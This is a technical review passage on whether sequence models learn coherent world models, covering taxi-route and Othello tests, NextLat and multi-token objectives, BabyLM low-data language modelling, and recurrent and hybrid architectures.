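In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) define when a model has recovered a world with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. It has done so if, after any history, the continuations possible under the model are exactly those legal from the state the history leads to. In practice, models give every token at least a tiny probability, so the researchers count a continuation as possible only if each of its tokens has a probability above 1%.

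A model that meets this definition treats two histories alike if and only if they end in the same state. It also updates correctly after each event, because the same conditions apply to the history extended by that event.

A model that always identifies exactly which next tokens are legal has recovered the world behind its data, but a model that is nearly always right may be far from recovering it. In a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, players may drop a disc into any column that isn't full, and they continue until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of board positions, although it has no information about the board.

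A predictive state need not meet this standard, because it depends only on the probabilities of what follows in the data, not on any outside description of the world. Suppose the data contains only shortest routes through a city. Two cars in different neighbourhoods may both be two blocks west of their destinations, so both routes continue "east, east, stop". The two histories then belong to the same causal state (a group of histories with identical futures). A model that stored only the remaining turns would have a perfect belief state for this data, but it could not reroute a car after a wrong turn because it would not have stored the car's location.

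A predictive state can also contain more information than the map requires. If every ride in the data ends within 100 turns, the number of turns already made helps predict what comes next, even though it has nothing to do with the streets.

### The Manhattan taxi test

Vafa and colleagues generated routes between real taxi pick-up and drop-off points in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gives the start, the destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "southwest", but not the map.

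They trained separate transformers by next-token prediction on three kinds of routes: shortest paths, shortest paths on maps with randomly altered street lengths, and random walks. They then ran four main tests:

- The next-turn test checks whether the model's top choice is a legal turn.
- The compression test takes two routes of equal length that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The team samples 30 continuations from the model after the first route, then computes the probability of each token after the second. The pair passes only if every token in every continuation is above 1%, and the compression score is the share of pairs that pass.
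- The distinction test uses two routes that lead to different states. Its recall score is the share of continuations legal after only one of the routes that the model also treats as possible after only that one.
- The detour test replaces some of the model's turns with other legal turns and checks whether it still completes a valid route.

| Training routes | Number of routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% random detours | Valid routes, 75% random detours |
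|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | About 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Altered shortest paths | 31 million | About 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 91 million | About 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The next-turn test doesn't distinguish these models, but the other tests show large differences. The random-walk model scored 100% on compression when the continuations were one turn long, so its compression failures appear only with longer continuations.

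The shortest-path results fit the example of the two cars. Shortest routes never show what to do after a wrong turn, so a model can predict them well without a state that would help it recover from one. Random walks include all kinds of turns, so predicting them requires much more information about the streets.

The team also drew the map implied by each model's routes. Their method keeps the real intersections, uses real streets where it can, and invents a street only when a model makes an illegal turn. Even for the random-walk model, the map had streets labelled "northwest" that ran east, and many streets that would have to pass over others. As a control, the team added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so random errors alone do not explain the model's mistakes. The paper describes the models as "very far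 from recovering the true street map".

The kind of training data also mattered in the board game Othello. A model trained on championship games scored 0 on compression, while one trained on synthetic games scored 0.98. When random legal moves replaced 10% of each model's moves, the championship model completed a legal game 5% of the time and the synthetic model 97% of the time.

### The taxi test with other training objectives

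Teoh and colleagues repeated the test on the random walks to compare NextLat with other objectives. They trained for six passes over the data instead of one, because performance was still improving after the first pass. The methods that predict several steps ahead predicted eight.

| Objective | Legal next turn | Valid routes | Compression | Effective rank | Valid routes, 75% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
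| Next-token prediction | 100% | 97.0% | 0.65 | 160.1 | 85% |
| Multi-token prediction | 100% | 98.1% | 0.64 | 57.7 | 95% |
| Joint multi-token prediction | 100% | 97.1% | 0.32 | 215.8 | 87% |
| NextLat | 100% | 98.7% | 0.71 | 52.7 | 95% |

Effective rank measures how many directions a model's hidden states spread over. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the total spread along each direction (computed from the singular values of the hidden states), the effective rank is

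exp(−p₁ ln p₁ − p₂ ln p₂ − …).

States spread equally over 50 directions have an effective rank of 50. If one direction has 90% of the spread and another has 10%, the effective rank is about 1.4. Teoh and colleagues treat a low effective rank as a sign of a compact world model, but like the dimension count in the five-process experiment, it doesn't show that the network has discarded its history.

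NextLat has the best score or ties for it in every column, but the results for multi-token prediction do not fit the belief-state explanation well. Multi-token prediction has no belief-state guarantee, yet it matched NextLat on detours and came close on effective rank. It fell short mainly on compression, where it was no better than next-token prediction. Joint multi-token prediction has a guarantee if its horizon is long enough for the data, but it had the worst compression and effective rank. Whether a method has a guarantee is therefore a poor predictor of how well it does on this test.

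One likely reason is that the streets are easier to learn from separate predictions than the three-bit XOR source, where each future bit on its own is independent of the past. In Manhattan, the probabilities of the second, third and fourth turns ahead each depend on the taxi's location, so predicting them separately already pushes a model to represent that location.

*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) retested the released next-token and NextLat models and found smaller differences. Compression was 0.52 for next-token prediction and 0.56 for NextLat. On a harder version of the detour test, which forces the legal turn to which the model assigns the lowest probability, success was 77.5% for next-token prediction and 78.5% for NextLat. The paper didn't include multi-token prediction in these tests.

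NextLat had a clearer advantage in the hidden states. Given the hidden state at one intersection and a legal move, a linear probe identified the next intersection 94.8% of the time for NextLat and 81.9% for the next-token model. This is expected, since NextLat trains the model to predict its next state. However, a second test gave the opposite ranking. Beckmann and colleagues inserted the code for an intersection into the network, supplied a move, and checked which intersections' codes grew most. The correct one was in the top five 17.5% of the time for NextLat and 39.7% for next-token prediction. They trust this test less because it gives the model only one earlier position, while the model normally uses several.

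These results don't show how well the models learn from limited data. The 91 million random walks contain about 4.7 billion tokens, so each street appears roughly 450,000 times on average, and training in the later comparison made six passes over them. Repeating the comparison with far fewer routes would show whether NextLat needs less data to learn the streets.

### Merging different routes to the same place

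In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) suggest why multi-token prediction does so well without a guarantee. If two histories lead to the same token several steps later, training the model to predict that token tends to pull their hidden states together. Their mathematical analysis relies on a linear approximation of training, but they also measured the effect in small transformers.

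These transformers learned to find routes through graphs with 100 nodes. The team compared the hidden states of different routes using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and about 0 for unrelated ones. They call the similarity between routes with the same goal that are about to reach the same position "belief compression". Routes with the same goal but different positions serve as a control:

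| Graph | Objective | Same goal, same position | Same goal, different positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Next token | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Random | Next four tokens | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Street-like | Next token | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Street-like | Next four tokens | 0.32 | 0.12 |

On the street-like graph, multi-token prediction mostly merged routes that reached the same position. On the random graph, it also pulled together routes at different positions, and the gap between the two columns fell from 0.18 to 0.14. Zhong and colleagues describe the increases in the controls as minor, but that description doesn't fit the random graph.

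Merging states that should stay separate can cause errors. In one demonstration, a small linear model learned only the routes A→C→E and B→D→E. Because C and D both lead to E, training the model to predict two steps ahead as well strengthened the link from A to D, which never occurs in the data. In the transformers, the total probability of legal moves fell from 99.5% to 98.5% on the random graph and from 99.8% to 98.9% on the street-like one.

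The team then trained models on the shortest taxi routes. Predicting eight tokens raised the average similarity between hidden states for the same intersection and destination from 0.69 to 0.82, but the compression score barely changed, from 0.108 to 0.114, with a standard error of 0.011. On the random walks, multi-token prediction cut the effective rank by almost two thirds but also left compression unchanged. More similar or more compact hidden states therefore don't necessarily make a model's continuations more consistent.

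Zhong and colleagues' own method also trains each prediction to match the hidden state the model later reaches. This raised compression to 0.143 and, with 1% detours, raised the share of valid routes from 71.6% to 73.3%. The method resembles NextLat, but its extra layers predict later hidden states without receiving the tokens in between, so they don't learn a state update.

### A good map and an unreliable position

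The strange maps drawn from the models' routes don't prove that the models represent the streets inaccurately, because a model with an accurate map could still make wrong turns if it lost track of its position.

Beckmann and colleagues found that this is largely what happens in the original random-walk model. They averaged its hidden states at each intersection to get a code for it. For 99.6% of intersections, these codes identified the taxi's position at least 90% of the time on new rides. The model also uses the codes to choose moves. When the team replaced the code for the current intersection with the code for another intersection next to the goal, the model chose the correct move from that intersection in 93% of cases, compared with 8% for random codes.

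The model finds its position mainly from the codes it computed at earlier steps. On rides of about 30 moves, erasing those codes cut the accuracy of the current position from 99.8% to 14.8%. Keeping only the last six codes restored it to 91.7%, and erasing information about past moves instead left it at 99.0%. Next-token training had therefore produced something close to a running update of position, which the transformer architecture doesn't require.

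Errors arise because the codes for more than 4,500 intersections overlap. When the signal for the correct intersection gets weak, the code for another can take over, and the model may choose a move that is legal only there. More than half of the failures occurred when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its goal. Such situations made up 5.4% of steps in the map-drawing test but only 0.1% in ordinary rides.

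This also changes how to interpret the compression score. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, each pair ending at a shared intersection. The model correctly identified that intersection for both routes in every pair, yet 94 pairs failed the test. They then kept pairs of 12-move routes fixed and changed only the destination. The compression score fell from 0.98 when the destination was up to four moves away to 0.17 when it was more than 60 moves away.

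The test is very strict for long rides. With thirty continuations of 85 tokens each, a pair of routes passes only if all 2,550 tokens pass. If each token independently had a 1 in 3,700 chance of failing, about half of the pairs would fail. A low score can therefore come from rare errors late in a ride rather than from a failure to merge the two routes. A high score can also be misleading, because a model can allow the same wrong continuations after both routes. Early in one training run, the compression score was 0.40 when only 1.8% of rides stayed on real streets.

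NextLat's higher compression score may partly reflect more reliable tracking of position. On difficult rides, the NextLat model lost track of its position in 0.24% of steps, compared with 0.56% for the next-token model of the same size.

The training data made a bigger difference than the objective. In the model trained on altered shortest paths, the codes reliably identified only 17% of intersections. A lack of training is unlikely to be the reason, because that model processed about 8.4 billion tokens, counting repeats, compared with 4.7 billion for the original random-walk model.

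### How a model extrapolates from a small dataset

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of world models that is closer to the question of limited data. Its inductive bias probe adapts a trained model to a small new dataset and checks whether the model extrapolates according to the true state of the world.

Suppose an agent moves along a line with five positions, starting at the left end. The histories "right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2. The researchers give each position a random label of 0 or 1 and fine-tune the model on 100 histories, each with the label of its final position. If the model has learned to represent histories by their final position, it should give these two the same label, even if only one of them was among the 100.

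The team repeats this with 100 random datasets. One score measures how consistently the model gives the same label to histories that end in the same state, and the other measures how well it separates histories that end in different states. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both scores are needed because a model that gives every history the same label would score 1 on the first.

In their best-known experiment, they trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the planets' orbits in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). They then fine-tuned copies of it to predict simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities. The copies often made similar predictions for very different states, and different predictions for similar states.

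The transformer also failed to learn Newton's law of gravitation, in which force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The team fine-tuned it to predict forces and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all wrong, including one proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). The same procedure recovered the correct law from a model that received the true state as input.

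This result needs careful interpretation because a belief state for orbits doesn't have to contain everything in Newton's law. A planet's mass hardly affects its orbit around a much heavier star, so the orbit reveals almost nothing about the mass, even though the force on the planet is proportional to it. The team partly addressed this by including two labelled points from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion does reveal both masses, and again found a wrong law. In a separate test on our solar system, they rescaled the forces for each planet to remove the effect of its mass, but the predictions were still poor, so missing information about mass doesn't explain the whole failure.

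### Comparing architectures

The same probe allows a comparison of architectures after next-token training:

| Network | Line: same state | Line: different states | Othello: same state | Othello: different states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
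| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

On the line with five positions, the transformer did worst on both scores and the LSTM did best. The transformer could in principle find the position by subtracting left moves from right moves, so the task doesn't require a step-by-step update. Its low scores suggest that it is less likely than the recurrent networks to organise histories by position, although the networks also differ in depth and size.

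The advantage of recurrent networks doesn't carry over to Othello. The transformer was the most consistent across histories that lead to the same board, while the LSTM was the worst on both scores. Next-token training didn't clearly help the transformer. A version without this training scored 0.71 and 0.84 on the Othello tests, so training on 20 million games left the first score about the same and lowered the second.

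Vafa and colleagues suggest that the models group histories by which moves are legal next. In both worlds, the models were more likely to give two different states the same label if they allowed the same next moves. When the team fine-tuned models to predict the whole Othello board, many of the predicted boards were wrong but still had the correct set of legal moves. Training to predict the next token would favour learning this grouping first, because the legal moves determine which tokens can come next.

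The grouping doesn't rule out a more detailed world model, though. In the random-walk taxi model, Beckmann and colleagues found that intersections with the same legal moves have codes that are similar but still distinct for each intersection. This similarity makes errors less harmful, because when the model confuses two such intersections, its next move is usually still legal. A smaller taxi model learned the legal moves early in training and learned to distinguish individual intersections later.

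The inductive bias probe uses small datasets only after a model's main training on millions of sequences. It therefore tests how a trained model generalises from a few new examples, not whether a model can learn a world from limited data.

### Does a useful model need one coherent map?

A model can perform its task well and still fail these tests. The shortest-path taxi model found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of start and destination, although its compression score was only 0.10. Vafa and colleagues also gave language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues allowed only one arrangement. But when two sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it usually judged at least one further clue differently depending on which set it had read, so its compression score was 0.21.

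Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, argues that a good state keeps what its task requires, rather than as much information as possible. Predicting observations, choosing actions and working out what would have happened after a different action can each require a different state. By this standard, a taxi model that only gives directions to drivers who always follow them doesn't need a complete map.

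This is a good reason not to treat a low compression score as proof that a model is useless. But the shortest-path model hasn't learned a general algorithm. Replacing 1% of its turns with random legal ones reduced the share of its routes that were valid from 99% to 69%. Kim also points out that passive observation can't generally show what would happen under other actions without further assumptions, and training data made up of shortest routes contains very few wrong turns.

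A coherent map isn't enough for reliable navigation either. On the harder detour test, the original random-walk model made an illegal move in about a quarter of rides despite its accurate internal map. Beckmann and colleagues then strengthened the signal for the correct position after every move, which raised its success from 63% to 72%. The smaller next-token model reached 77.5% without the strengthened signal. Its internal map was about as accurate as the random-walk model's, but it lost its position about a third as often on difficult rides.

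## Language models trained on limited text

Much of what a language model learns from ordinary text, such as which words tend to occur together, involves no state tracking. A bias that saves thousands of examples on modular addition could therefore make little difference to a language model. The most direct evidence comes from BabyLM, a yearly competition for language models trained on little text.

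### The BabyLM challenge

BabyLM models are trained on an amount of text closer to what a child hears than to what commercial models are trained on. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces English tracks with 10 million and 100 million words and a new multilingual track for the 2026 edition. Yang and colleagues explain that a model may process at most ten times as many words in training as its corpus contains, which allows ten passes over the full text. The rules don't limit computing power. The 10-million-word corpus is about 13 million tokens.

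Nine scores make up the ranking. These five are the most relevant here:

| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| BLiMP | Whether the model gives the grammatical one of two nearly identical sentences the higher probability |
| EWoK | Whether the model uses context to judge which statement about the world is plausible |
| COMPS | Whether the model assigns properties to the right concepts, including newly named ones |
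| Entity Tracking | Whether the model knows the state of an object after a series of moves or changes |
| Reading | How well the model's predictions explain human reading behaviour |

Entity Tracking is the closest to the synthetic tasks, so a better belief state should help most there.

The Reading score is based on surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to a word. People tend to read surprising words more slowly. Simpler factors, such as word length and frequency, explain some of the variation in reading times, and the score is the share of the remaining variation that surprisal explains. If the simpler factors explain 20% of the variation and adding surprisal raises this to 24%, the score is 0.04/0.80, or 5%.

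### NextLat on 10 million words

*Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil, 2026) tested NextLat on BabyLM together with a change to the attention mechanism. Ordinary attention selects earlier words and retrieves information about them. Relational attention selects them too, but retrieves a description of how each one relates to the current word, plus a label such as the distance between them. The simplest version retrieves only the label. In the "dual attention" models, some of the 12 attention heads in each layer were relational and the rest ordinary. Neither kind of head compresses the history.

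The NextLat runs used a horizon of one step. The fairest comparisons are between models with the same architecture, the same number of parameters after training and an untied output layer, meaning one that doesn't share its weights with the input layer:

| Network and test | Runs per objective | Next-token prediction | NextLat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual attention, BLiMP | 8 | 69.42% | 70.25% |
| Ordinary transformer, BLiMP | 3 | 68.16% | 67.68% |
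| Ordinary transformer, Entity Tracking | 3 | 19.14% | 16.64% |
| Ordinary transformer, Reading | 3 | 7.16% | 7.36% |

NextLat raised the dual attention models' BLiMP score by 0.83 points. Scores from runs that differed only in random seed had a standard deviation of 0.54 points, so a gap this large between two sets of eight runs is unlikely to be seed noise alone. However, in the team's statistical model, which covers more dual attention runs with other settings, NextLat had no significant effect on BLiMP (p = 0.216). Tying the output layer to the input layer, without NextLat, raised the score by almost as much, 0.76 points.

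On the ordinary transformer, the architecture NextLat was designed for, the BLiMP score fell by 0.48 points when NextLat was added. With only three runs in each condition, chance could easily produce a difference of about this size. These runs are the closest existing test of whether pressure to form a belief state helps a transformer learn language from scarce text, and they show no benefit for grammar.

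Changing the attention mechanism had a larger effect. The best dual attention configuration scored 70.66%, compared with 68.16% for the best ordinary transformer. The two configurations also differ in their initial weights, in the nonlinear function inside each layer and in whether the output layer is tied, so attention may not explain all of the 2.5-point difference. But a dual attention version with the same nonlinear function as the ordinary transformer still scored 70.04%, so the nonlinear function probably doesn't explain most of the gain. The gains were largest on structural rules such as subject–verb agreement. Adding more relational heads didn't always help, as models with 9 or 11 relational heads out of 12 scored about 68.2%, compared with 70.3% for those with 6.

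### Entity tracking and human reading

The drop in Entity Tracking on the ordinary transformer isn't good evidence that NextLat does harm, because scores on this test are very noisy for models this weak. Untying the output layer, which has no obvious connection to tracking objects, raised the ordinary transformer's score from 14.3% to 19.1%. On 100 million words, three next-token runs that differed only in their seed scored 20.8%, 20.8% and 33.6%. In single-seed comparisons on the larger corpus, NextLat raised the score by 0.8 points with one optimiser and lowered it by 0.6 points with another. This much noise could hide a modest benefit, but the results show no sign of a large one.

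One possible reason is that the models had little history to compress. Brasoveanu and colleagues blocked attention across the marks that separate utterances, and the NextLat loss also skipped those boundaries. In conversation, the whole history at a given word might be half a sentence, and the models never had to follow an object from one utterance to the next during training. This may not be the full explanation, though. The team also trained an 18-layer NextLat model on 100 million words, first on utterances and then on whole documents. It scored 8.5 points higher than a version without the switch on an additional set of language tests that includes question answering, but its Entity Tracking score stayed at about 20%.

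The evidence is better for human reading. Across the team's 10-million-word runs, NextLat models explained significantly more of the variation in reading measures than next-token models did. This fits a psychological theory, cited by Brasoveanu and colleagues, that people must immediately compress what they hear or read because their memory of the exact words fades within moments. But relational attention improved grammar while slightly worsening the fit to human reading, so a closer fit doesn't imply better knowledge of the language. The reading data also cover only 205 sentences.

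With ten times as much text, NextLat had almost no effect on grammar scores. One pair of 12-layer dual attention models scored 79.81% on BLiMP with next-token prediction and 79.75% with NextLat, a gap much smaller than the variation of about a point in the next-token score between seeds. The NextLat model did better on five of seven language-understanding tasks after further training on each, but the two models also differed in whether their output layer was tied.

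The team's two best entries trained on 100 million words used NextLat and ranked 6th and 7th out of 55 at the time of writing. They had two to three times as many parameters as the official GPT-2 baseline and used a different optimiser, so their ranking is weak evidence of NextLat's effect. The NextLat entry trained on 10 million words ranked 8th out of 127 on BLiMP but 53rd overall.

### Recurrent networks on the same budget

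Recurrent networks can't avoid compressing their history, so they provide another test. Haller, Golde and Akbik (2024), in *BabyHGRN*, trained five architectures with 300 to 360 million parameters each on BabyLM's 10 million words:

| Network | BLiMP | EWoK | Average, including a BLiMP supplement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 62.6% | 50.5% | 56.0% |
| LSTM | 62.3% | 50.5% | 54.8% |
| Mamba | 64.4% | 50.4% | 56.7% |
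| xLSTM | 64.7% | 49.5% | 57.0% |
| HGRN2 | 67.1% | 49.9% | 57.5% |

xLSTM is a modern version of the LSTM, and HGRN2 is another recent recurrent design. Three of the four recurrent networks did better than the transformer, but the LSTM did slightly worse. That is the reverse of the parity experiments, where the LSTM learned from far fewer examples than the transformer and Mamba-style updates were too restricted. Whatever helps HGRN2 on grammar is therefore probably not the ability to track states in general. On EWoK, every network was at chance, which is 50%.

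The differences are also less certain than they appear in the table, because Haller and colleagues trained each network for five passes, reported the pass that scored best on these same tests, and didn't give the variation between seeds for this comparison. A larger HGRN2 model with a billion parameters averaged 59.7% on four tests, slightly below the 60.8% of BabyLlama, a transformer baseline, but the two were trained on different text.

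When a second HGRN2 model of the same size was trained to match the first model's predicted probabilities as well as the actual next words, the average rose to about 62%, and BLiMP rose from 69.4% to 72.1%. The second model had the same architecture and used no new text, so the gain came from richer training targets. NextLat also supplies richer targets, which is another reason not to attribute all its gains to compression.

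The best BabyLM methods have mostly changed the training task in other ways. According to *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024), the strongest of 31 submissions in the two English tracks was GPT-BERT, which combines next-token prediction with filling in hidden words. A model that fills in hidden words can use the text on both sides of a gap, so it has no particular need to summarise the past.

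### More computation on the same text

The looped transformers described earlier reuse an update but don't have a small state. Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026) tested a similar design, RecursiveGPT, on BabyLM text in *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*. RecursiveGPT applies the same block of layers to every token 16 or 24 times.

RecursiveGPT's reuse of layers is meant to limit overfitting. As ordinary transformers trained on a fixed corpus grew larger, their training loss kept falling, but their scores on some tests levelled off or declined, especially with the least text. Training ordinary models for more passes over the text, to match RecursiveGPT's computation, made their results worse on both corpora. Reusing a block of layers adds computation without adding many parameters that could memorise the text.

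| Words | Network | Parameters | BLiMP | Average of three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | Best ordinary transformer | 28.7 million | 70.1% | 45.1% |
| 10 million | RecursiveGPT, 16 repeats | 27.6 million | 71.0% | 45.8% |
| 100 million | Best ordinary transformer | 1.22 billion | 79.7% | 63.5% |
| 100 million | RecursiveGPT, 24 repeats | 404 million | 80.7% | 63.9% |

The gains, averaged over three seeds, are consistent but small. For models trained on 10 million words, the gains depend on storing the vocabulary compactly, because it would otherwise use up much of a small model's parameters. In a single-seed test without compact storage, a RecursiveGPT of about the same size averaged 44.1%, below the ordinary transformer.

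The expected benefit again does not appear on Entity Tracking. When trained on 10 million words, RecursiveGPT scored 24.5%, compared with 34.6% for GPT-BERT. When trained on 100 million words, it scored 34.4%, compared with 30.9% for GPT-BERT. Gülbahar and colleagues distrust the test because GPT-BERT did worse with ten times as much text.

### What repeated text teaches

Whether a model learns to use earlier information also depends on whether that information helps it predict the training text. Yang and colleagues compared two ways of adding related text to a 10-million-word corpus, and an autonomous AI research system ran the experiments. They followed a passage with either an exact copy or a paraphrase. The models learned by filling in hidden words.

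The test measured how much seeing an original passage helped a model fill in words in a restatement of that passage, counting only words that didn't appear in the original. Training on passages paired with restatements increased this help by 0.80 nats, which multiplies the typical probability of the right word by about 2.2. Training on passages paired with exact copies reduced it by 0.81 nats. Both changes are relative to a model trained without either kind of pair. A plausible explanation for the reduction is that a model can fill gaps in a copy by finding the matching word, so it gets no practice in using the passage's meaning.

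Both effects were much smaller when the two passages of a pair were in separate training windows, where the model couldn't see them together. The harm therefore comes mainly from having an exact copy in the same window, not from making several passes over a corpus. A model this team built from restated text had the highest overall score in the 10-million-word track on 8 September 2026, at 42.25. The team's recipe doesn't use NextLat, and it shows that changing the data can also improve how a model uses context.

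### Fewer tokens, or better use of the same tokens

Most of the stronger results in language modelling come from training on ample text, where data efficiency means how fast a model learns from fresh text. A model that reaches a given score after 3 trillion tokens is more efficient in this sense than one that needs 6 trillion, but it might not learn more from ten passes over 10 million words. Memorising repeated text lowers the training loss but does little to lower the loss on fresh text, so the faster model might also overfit sooner when trained repeatedly on a small corpus. The studies below all use text that is fresh or nearly so.

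### NextLat on web text

Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages, over 7,000 times as many as in the smaller BabyLM corpus. They then averaged accuracy over eight standard tests. Perplexity is a measure of uncertainty about the next token, where a perplexity of 10 corresponds to choosing among 10 equally likely tokens:

| Objective | Perplexity (lower is better) | Average accuracy |
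|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 10.52 | 58.82% |
| Multi-token prediction, horizon 2 | 11.00 | 58.69% |
| Joint multi-token prediction, horizon 2 | 11.18 | 58.63% |
| NextLat, horizon 1 | 10.83 | 58.79% |
| NextLat, horizon 2 | 10.88 | 59.21% |

At horizon 1, where the belief-state theorem already applies, NextLat was as accurate as next-token prediction. At horizon 2 it was 0.39 points more accurate, with gains on five of the eight tests and losses on three. Teoh and colleagues call the improvements modest and inconsistent, and suggest that larger models may be needed to see more. NextLat also made next-token prediction slightly worse, though less so than the other added objectives did. This matters because the theorem assumes perfect next-token prediction.

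An experiment with speculative decoding gives clearer evidence that the hidden states contain a usable update. In this method, a small network drafts several tokens and the full model checks them all at once, which speeds up generation if most of the drafts are right. NextLat's dynamics model can draft tokens by repeatedly predicting the next hidden state and choosing a token from it. On Wikipedia text, the full model accepted an average of 4.6 drafted tokens per check, although the dynamics model had trained on only two steps at a time. Generation was 3.2 times as fast as normal.

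The learned transitions stay accurate for several steps beyond their training horizon, as a reusable update should. But those steps cover only a few tokens of text, many of which are easy to predict. The result doesn't show that the state keeps track of facts over a long passage, and it had little effect on the full model's accuracy.

### Olmo Hybrid

Olmo Hybrid, the 7-billion-parameter model that Merrill and colleagues compared with the transformer Olmo 3, shows larger savings. It matched Olmo 3 on the MMLU exam with 49% fewer training tokens and reached the same loss on web text with 35% fewer. Its recurrent layers replaced only layers that attended to a limited window of recent tokens, so the hybrid could still look up anything in the text.

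The two large models differ in a few other training details, so Merrill and colleagues also ran a stricter comparison with models of 60 million to 1 billion parameters. They used the same data, optimiser settings and evaluation for every architecture, and fitted the results to the formula

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants estimated from the results. A smaller B means that a model needs less data to reach the same loss. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, B was 94.9 for the transformer and 83.7 for the hybrid, and their uncertainty ranges didn't overlap. To bring the last term down to the same value, the transformer needs (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22), or about 1.8 times as many tokens.

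The team projected a saving of 1.3 times for models with 1 billion parameters and 1.9 times for models with 70 billion, though the second figure is a long extrapolation. When all five constants could vary, the uncertainty ranges mostly overlapped. The formula also can't simply be extended to BabyLM, because the study's smallest training run used about 600 million tokens, about 46 times as many as the 10-million-word corpus contains.

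Merrill and colleagues explain the savings by expressive power, meaning the range of computations an architecture can represent. They treat language modelling as many separate skills, some of which come up much more often than others. A model learns a skill once it has seen enough relevant tokens. It needs only a modest number if its architecture can represent the rule behind the skill, and many more if it has to approximate the rule with a large lookup table.

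Suppose a skill matters for one token in a million, and learning it takes 1,000 relevant tokens if the model learns a rule but 10,000 if it memorizes a table. A model that can represent the rule learns the skill after a billion tokens, while a model that needs the table takes 10 billion. Over many skills, this difference would lower the first model's whole loss curve. The parity example showed the same contrast between a rule and a table, and here it applies to ordinary text.

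One of the team's experiments counts against this explanation. On the synthetic state-tracking task with 128 updates, removing negative multipliers from the recurrent layers cut the hybrid's accuracy from nearly perfect to 36%. On ordinary text, however, removing them barely changed how the hybrid improved with scale. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that the recurrent layers may help for some other reason, such as more stable training, but note that the hybrid without negative multipliers may still have other expressive advantages over a transformer.

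The type of recurrent layer mattered as well. The table gives the average loss in bits per byte, the number of bits needed to encode each byte of test text, for models of about 1 billion parameters:

| Network | Bits per byte (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Hybrid with Gated DeltaNet layers, as in Olmo Hybrid | 0.669 |
| Gated DeltaNet layers only | 0.677 |
| Transformer | 0.682 |
| Hybrid with Mamba-2 layers | 0.698 |
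| Mamba-2 layers only | 0.72 |

A purely recurrent network slightly outperformed the transformer, so a fixed-size state is not a serious disadvantage for modelling this kind of text. But the Mamba-2 networks also have a fixed-size state and did worse, so compression alone doesn't explain the hybrid's data savings.

### The Latent Recurrent Transformer

In *Latent Recurrent Transformer*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) added recurrence while keeping all of the attention. Like the Full-bandwidth Transformer, their model passes a hidden state from each token to the next. The state comes from a middle layer and feeds into the layers that process the next token, so early layers can use results the model computed at the previous token.

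Training again uses parallel passes instead of going token by token. The first pass computes provisional states for the whole text. The model then updates half of the positions, followed by the other half, using the improved states. This takes about twice as much computation per token as ordinary training.

With 1.3 billion parameters and about 13 billion training tokens, the better of two versions of the Latent Recurrent Transformer reached a loss of 0.752 bits per byte, compared with 0.767 for the baseline. Both models were trained on the same amount of text, so this is a gain in data efficiency, though it required extra computation. A transformer that ran its layers twice on each token, without passing any state along the text, reached 0.753, so the extra computation may explain much of the gain. The Latent Recurrent Transformer's practical advantage is that it needs only one pass per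 token when it generates text.

The gain was smaller at equal training computation. For models with 2.1 billion parameters at one of the larger budgets, the basic version reached 0.695 bits per byte and the ordinary transformer 0.699, although the ordinary transformer had processed twice as many tokens. The ordinary transformer must have seen some text more than once, contrary to what Huang and colleagues say, because by their formula it processed about 168 billion tokens from a dataset of 100 billion. It therefore probably saw less than twice as much distinct text as the basic version.

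The model also depends surprisingly little on a long chain of updates. Huang and colleagues gave it prompts of 1,024 tokens and measured its predictions for the next 1,024. Processing the prompt one token at a time, with each state feeding into the next, improved these predictions by only 0.0008 bits per byte over processing it in a single parallel pass. On web text, attention to the earlier tokens supplied nearly all the information the model needed, whereas cutting the chain on parity or ball swaps would remove information the task needs.
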